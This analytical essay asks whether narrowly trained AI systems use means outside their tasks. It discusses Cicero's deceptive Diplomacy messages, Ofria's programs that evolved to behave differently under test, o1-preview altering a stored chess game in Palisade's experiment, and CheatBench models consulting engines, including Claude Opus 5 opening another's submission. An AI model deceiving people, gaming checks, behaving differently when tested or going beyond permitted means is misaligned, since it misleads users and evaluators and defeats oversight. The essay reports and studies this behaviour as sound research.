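People found further faults in Lean in 2026 with the help of AI. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account of a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it in July. This time the fault was in the kernel itself, and the developers posted a fix within an hour of the report. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another fault, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review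 code. Both accounts show that even software built for checking proofs still has routes that an optimiser could find, though neither describes a specialist that learned an exploit in training.

### A chess search that fills the computer's memory

The comment about chess programs under Shah's essay led to a debate about whether AlphaZero could learn such a trick. One commenter replied that a tree search would never discover killing other programs, although an evolved chess program might. Another then described a hypothetical scenario, modelled on the tic-tac-toe program, in which a tree search could do it.

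1. The search stores the positions it examines. If the programmer has set no limit, or has set it wrongly, the stored tree grows until the computer runs out of memory.
2. The operating system ends a program to free some memory. On Linux, this may be a different program from the one that used too much.
3. The search now has room for a larger tree, so it evaluates positions more accurately and wins more often.
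4. The network learns to favour positions that make the search spread widely early in the game, because better results tend to follow.

The network has learned only that one way of searching leads to better results. It never represents the other programs or the operating system.

For this to happen, the search must be able to fill the memory, the operating system must end some other program, and the chess program must use the freed memory to search further. This must all happen during training, and the network must be able to influence the outcome and benefit from it. The commenter concedes that AlphaZero's network might not be able to detect the benefit, and thinks the scenario is more plausible for designs in which the network directly controls how the search tree grows.

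AlphaZero's published settings make it even less likely. Suppose each stored position takes 480 bytes, enough for 30 moves at 16 bytes each. The 800 simulations allowed per move in training would then need about 0.4 megabytes. In a match, at 80,000 positions a second for a minute, the search could need about 2.3 gigabytes for a single move, but the network's parameters are fixed by then, so it can't learn from the result. Extra memory in training would not deepen the search either, because of the limit of 800 simulations. And since AlphaZero plays both sides in training, a better search would tend to help both players equally.

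The original commenter replied that the story depends on how the program and the operating system manage memory. A programmer who thought about those details could simply limit the program's memory, but a theorem about utility maximisers would not lead a programmer to think about them. This is a good point about prevention, and it fits the Lean case, where a routine check would have been enough. But it does little to support the claim that narrow programs stay within their tasks. The other tic-tac-toe programmers could also have limited the size of their boards, but they did not think of it until a distant move crashed their programs.

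### Effects without a plan

For training to produce behaviour like this, some candidate must produce the relevant output at least once, the output must raise its score, and the training method must then make that output more common. This can happen even if the score rose for a reason the designers did not intend. So a system can come to affect things outside its task without wanting anything outside it or having any model of what it affects.

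It is debatable whether the tic-tac-toe network used outside means. Its opening move was common because it crashed other programs, but the network never compared games with and without a crash. The network alone would fail Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, since it would keep playing distant moves against opponents with plenty of memory until somebody evolved it further. The network and the evolutionary algorithm together would probably pass, because further generations would drop the move once it stopped winning. The training process as a whole used the crash as a means to win, and the network only acquired the habit of playing the move.

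The tic-tac-toe network weakens the argument from specialists in a way that AlphaZero, with its closed design, could not. In one sense the network supports the argument's conclusion, since its disposition was hardly more than a habit of opening far away. But that narrow disposition still had effects outside the game. Anyone who wants to rely on a specialist staying within its task needs to know which of its outputs can affect something outside that task, and whether the results can feed back into its score.

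The cases also raise a problem for Omohundro's prediction, although they seem to confirm part of it. He assumed an agent that understands its situation, and some of the interference he predicted can evidently arise with much less understanding. But a system that learns only by trial and error has a much shorter reach than his robot. The robot guards its plug before anyone has touched it, whereas a tic-tac-toe network could learn to prevent a shutdown only if some networks in training had happened to prevent one and scored better because of it. Such a system also has no plan for finding another route when one is closed, though further training may find one. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg's users eventually stopped its tricks by changing the tests or forbidding certain behaviour.

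Trial and error can also make a program sensitive to things outside its task if its inputs carry the necessary information. In another of the stories, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system tested the new program in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, and programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half of the time had an even chance of passing the test.

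These programs had no concept of Ofria or of a test, but they behaved differently during a test because their inputs were different then, and the programs that responded to the difference survived. A system that already knows a lot about computers and testing, such as a language model that tampers with a chess game, may not need to find a route like this by chance in training before using it.

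## Game players built on language models

A language model is trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so a game player built on one can contain information about people, computers and many other things outside its game. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with its opponents in ordinary English. In 2025, researchers asked general-purpose language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them broad access to the computer running the game.

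### How Cicero plays Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for supply centres on a map. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. One player's unit can support another's, so players need allies, but no promise is binding.

A program that trains only against itself can approach unbeatable play in a game between two opponents, but in a game with possible allies it may settle on habits that people find incomprehensible. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that an earlier self-play program was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly against several humans, even when players could not talk. They therefore trained Cicero's planner through self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour.

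The planner starts by predicting what everybody else will do. It uses an imitation policy, τ, which gives the probability that a human would choose each action a after the conversation so far. It also uses an estimate, Q(a), of how well that action would turn out for the player. In each round of the calculation, the predicted probability of an action is proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ).

Suppose England has promised to retreat. The imitation policy gives retreating a probability of 0.8 and attacking 0.2, but attacking is worth 0.25 to England and retreating 0.20. If λ is 0.1, the planner assigns an attack a probability of 29%. If λ is 0.01, so that self-interest counts for more, the probability rises to 97%.

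Cicero then chooses its own action by maximising

u(a) + 0.003 · log τ(a),

where u(a) is the expected value of the action against those predictions. The second term slightly favours actions that fit what Cicero has told people.

The language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, learned first from internet text and then from nearly 13 million messages that people had sent in 40,408 online games. The researchers labelled each message with the moves it implied, so the model learned to write messages that fit a given set of moves. During play, the planner supplies the moves. For example, if the plan is to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the model writes a message asking Italy for support. Experts judged that 93% of the messages fitted Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a version that received neither the plan nor the state of the board.

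Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero's prospects. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest plan.

Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league between August and October 2022. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. No message sent during play suggested that an opponent had recognised it as an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes 24 further games in which two to four humans faced copies of Cicero. Cicero generally finished with more supply centres, but the humans could usually tell which players were bots, which suggests that it was better at tactics than at conversation.

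### The dispute over deception

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They base each message on the action Cicero plans at that moment, which they say maximises its honesty. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reject both that description and a developer's claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. They count a system as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than truth. Their definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals.

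Some of their evidence consists of broken agreements. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of forces, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. The planner's formula can explain such reversals. Suppose that after a promise, the imitation policy assigns a probability of 90% to keeping it and 5% to attacking. The formula then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × log(0.90 / 0.05), or about 0.009. If values run from 0 to 1, Cicero will attack as soon as it expects to gain more than about one percentage point. Cicero may have intended to keep the agreement when it wrote the message, as Meta's account requires, but England could not rely on it. A planner with the objective of doing well in the game is enough to produce this behaviour.

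Another case is harder for Meta to explain. Cicero, again playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend the North Sea against any invader, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues point out that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it arranged the betrayal before it made the promise.

At least two parts of the design could have contributed. The language model reads Cicero's conversations with all six other players, so the plot with Germany was in its input when it wrote to England. It had also learned from people who plot. The researchers tried to make it write honestly, but they acknowledge that hostile plans were sometimes unlike its training examples, since people rarely tell a victim about an attack in advance. In a test, the filter meant to block messages that contradicted Cicero's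 plan caught only about 65% of them.

The other possible source of the deception is the filter on Cicero's messages. For each candidate message, Cicero predicted how the other players would respond, and it discarded messages that made its planned action less advantageous. This check would probably have rejected a truthful warning to England and passed a reassurance. Cicero selected messages partly by their effect on other players, though it did not search for the most useful lie. Meta's description therefore seems too generous, even if no part of Cicero planned the deception from beginning to end.

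In the best-known example, Cicero's infrastructure went down for ten minutes, and when Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been. It replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The planner could not have invented this excuse, because its plans consist only of orders for units on the map. The excuse came from the language model, which receives the time since the last message as an input and had learned from human text, in which people often explain their absences. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. Even if it did, the game objective probably did no more than let the message through the filters.

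Misleading another player is legal in Diplomacy, so none of this involved means outside the game. Cicero's language model contained knowledge of the wider world and could in principle have produced messages asking an opponent for almost anything, but it did not plan. Planning was done by a separate component that represented only the game and evaluated conversation only by its effect on the current turn's orders.

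### Chess with access to the computer

Reasoning models combine general knowledge and planning in the same network. They are language models trained further to work through a problem in writing before they act. Early in 2025, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, asked seven language models, some of them reasoning models, to win at chess against Stockfish. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the models played Black and entered their moves through a command line that gave them access to the computer. None of them could have beaten Stockfish by ordinary play.

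According to TIME, the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between January 10 and February 13. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to get around the game in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview) did not try unless the researchers gave them hints. In some cases, the models altered the stored game instead of outplaying the engine.

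These rates are approximate, partly because companies change their models without notice. In preliminary tests, which the researchers left out of the final results, o1-preview tried more often. They think OpenAI may have tightened its safeguards in the meantime. Heavy demand for R1 also limited its reasoning time, so its success rate may be an underestimate.

*Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, a Chess.com article, reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly ever cheated at first, but did so more than two-thirds of the time after being given hints that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". They evidently had enough knowledge and access to cheat from the start.

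In one trial, o1-preview was losing and wrote that it needed to change its approach completely. It added that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then altered the position. Park and colleagues warn that written reasoning can misrepresent what produced a model's behaviour. Still, the model described a reason for looking beyond ordinary play before it did so. This makes its behaviour much closer to that of Omohundro's robot than to the evolved tic-tac-toe network's, because the network had no representation of why its distant move worked.

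### Results from 2026

Newer models still do this, at rates that depend heavily on the wording of the task. In a similar test that Dean Valentine published in 2026, a model could secretly consult a chess engine during a game. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 games for each model and each version of the instructions. The original instructions described a test of the ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90% of games, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the researchers changed that sentence to describe a test of "chess ability with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%.

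Twenty games are enough to show that the wording strongly affected Astra's behavior, but not that Fable would never consult the engine under the new wording. A model that consulted the engine in 14% of games would still have about a 5% chance of playing 20 games without doing so.

CheatBench also includes chess and Go tasks. An agent starts from a favourable position against another model, and a file on the computer shows how to reach a strong engine. Phan and colleagues count a call to that engine as cheating. They averaged the results with those from nine other kinds of work, including mathematics, writing and protein design.

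| Model | Cheating rate in chess and Go | Average score over all ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro never called the engine in chess or Go but cheated in every writing and drawing task, so a model's good behaviour in board games is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

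The software around a model also affects its results. Phan and colleagues ran some of the models, with their parameters unchanged, in both their developers' own agent software and a general-purpose alternative. In the general-purpose software, the board-game rate rose from 25% to 57.5% for Astra and from 50% to 94% for Muse Spark, but fell from 31% to 14% for Kimi K3.

### Comparison with AlphaZero

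| | AlphaZero | Cicero | Reasoning models at chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Win the game | Do well in a seven-player game | Win a game, as the instructions ask |
| Actions | Legal moves | Orders and messages to players | Moves and general computer commands |
| Inputs | The board and recent positions | The map, past orders and conversations | Instructions, the game, and files and program output |
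| Representations | Chess concepts | Game plans in the planner; patterns of human writing in the language model | Chess, computers, people and much else |
| Training | Self-play from random parameters | Human text, human games and self-play | Human text, then reinforcement learning on many kinds of problem |
| Outside means observed | None | None, though it misled players within the game | Altering the stored game or consulting an engine |

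The reasoning models differ from AlphaZero in nearly every row of the table. They can issue computer commands, but they also learned from human text, trained on many kinds of problem and received their aim as a sentence. Any of these differences might explain the use of means outside the game. Another difference is that AlphaZero could beat its opponents by playing well, and the models in the Palisade experiment could not.

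Some of the 2026 results slightly separate these factors. The wording experiment changed only one sentence, so it isolates an effect of instructions. The software comparison kept each model fixed and changed how it worked with the computer, although the two programs may have differed in several ways. Neither experiment varied the breadth of training. The most useful way to test its effect would be to compare a player trained only on chess with a generally trained one, both with the same access to a computer, but none of these experiments did this.

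### Why the models looked beyond the chessboard

One reading, which fits Omohundro's account well, is that a capable player will use outside means once it knows about them and can reach them. Unlike AlphaZero, o1-preview could read and change files on its computer, and it used that access. Other models with the same access did not. In the Palisade experiment, o1 and o3-mini never tried, and in 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 never called the engine during its board games. So access does not lead every capable model to use outside means. But Omohundro predicted such behaviour only where nobody has counteracted it, and these models' developers work to prevent cheating, so the models' restraint is weak evidence against him.

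On another reading, the behaviour comes from general training and is no evidence about specialist systems. Nobody reported training these models mainly to win at chess. They learned about files and programs from human writing, and reinforcement learning then rewarded them for solving hard problems. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the Palisade researchers, told TIME that training models on difficult challenges makes them "relentless". If so, they learned to search persistently for solutions while training on other problems, and did the same in chess.

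The experiments are weak evidence about narrow training objectives because the models' training was very broad, even though winning a chess game is a narrow assignment. The Palisade experiment also doesn't test the prediction in *Chess bots do not have goals* about a language model trained to play chess, because its models got the aim of winning from their instructions. Roughly these results would be expected whether narrow training can produce wide-reaching motivations or only broad training can, so they give little reason to prefer either view.

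But the objection does not support the argument from specialists either. It does not settle what would happen if a system with AlphaZero's objective could see and use its computer. A practical lesson also still holds, since people commonly give broadly trained models narrow assignments, and a narrow assignment evidently does not confine a model to narrow methods.

Critics of the Palisade experiment offered a more charitable reading, that the models did what they took their instructions to mean. Nobody had told the models that they were in a tournament or that the result would measure their skill at chess. Altering a saved game is ordinary for a programmer, and a puzzle about beating an unbeatable opponent may well have a solution that isn't a chess move. The wording experiment supports this reading. Phan and colleagues think that asking for a win over the best chess programs, which is impossible,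 makes it unclear what the user wants.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the Palisade result as a conflict between the assigned goal and the permitted ways to reach it. Once a model cannot win by legal play, cheating is close to the rational move. This explains why losing would encourage cheating, but it explains less about CheatBench's board games, where the agents started from favourable positions and Grok 4.7 still called the engine every time.

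Clearer instructions help some models much more than others. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the chess task, Astra and Fable never called the engine, but Muse Spark did so in 20% of games and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 87%. Misunderstanding doesn't explain Gemini's result well. OpenAI reports that in another test, with difficult or impossible tasks, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its target 48% of the time. Astra's result there and its 90% rate in the chess test without the added instruction may both reflect how clearly each task marked what was allowed, although the tests differ in other respects.

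An example from CheatBench's protein-design task also counts against misunderstanding as a complete explanation. Like BindCraft's, the task is to design a protein that binds to a target, but the agent could also read files. After a checker had rejected seven of its designs, Claude Opus 5 searched for a colleague's successful submission. According to a summary of its reasoning, it decided that it shouldn't look because using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities. Its next command opened the file. The researchers had set the checker to accept only sequences they had planted, so honest work could not have passed, but the model had still identified the expectation correctly before violating it.

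Each reading explains part of the evidence. The wording of the task accounts for much of the variation in the rates, and general training probably supplied the knowledge and persistence. Every case also required the ability to act on the computer. We cannot determine from these experiments how much of this reach a narrow training objective would have produced.

### Means and ends

The wider reach observed in these experiments was only in the means the models used. They altered a game or consulted an engine to succeed at the game they were playing. There are no reports from these experiments of a model arranging further games, trying to keep its computer for later use or pursuing an unrelated aim to the detriment of its assignment.

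The researchers would have had trouble detecting such an aim, though. Each trial lasted for one task, and they looked for particular shortcuts that would help with that task. A model that also wanted something else might behave the same way if the task gave it no chance to pursue that other aim. Similarly, the CoinRun agents behaved as if they wanted the coin until researchers moved it.

It is also unclear whether these models valued winning at chess for its own sake. Astra mostly stopped consulting the engine after the researchers reworded the instructions, although the engine was just as useful. A player that valued winning for its own sake should have kept using it. Winning was perhaps a means to completing the assignment, satisfying the user or earning a good score. These goals lie outside the game but not far outside the models' training, since developers train such models to do much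 the same things.

Whether a model is trying to satisfy the user or earn a good score matters most when the two conflict. Opus 5 noted that the person assessing it would be misled, then opened the file anyway, which fits caring about the score better than caring about the user. One episode cannot establish that this is a stable goal. Such a goal would come from training across many tasks, which AlphaZero never had.
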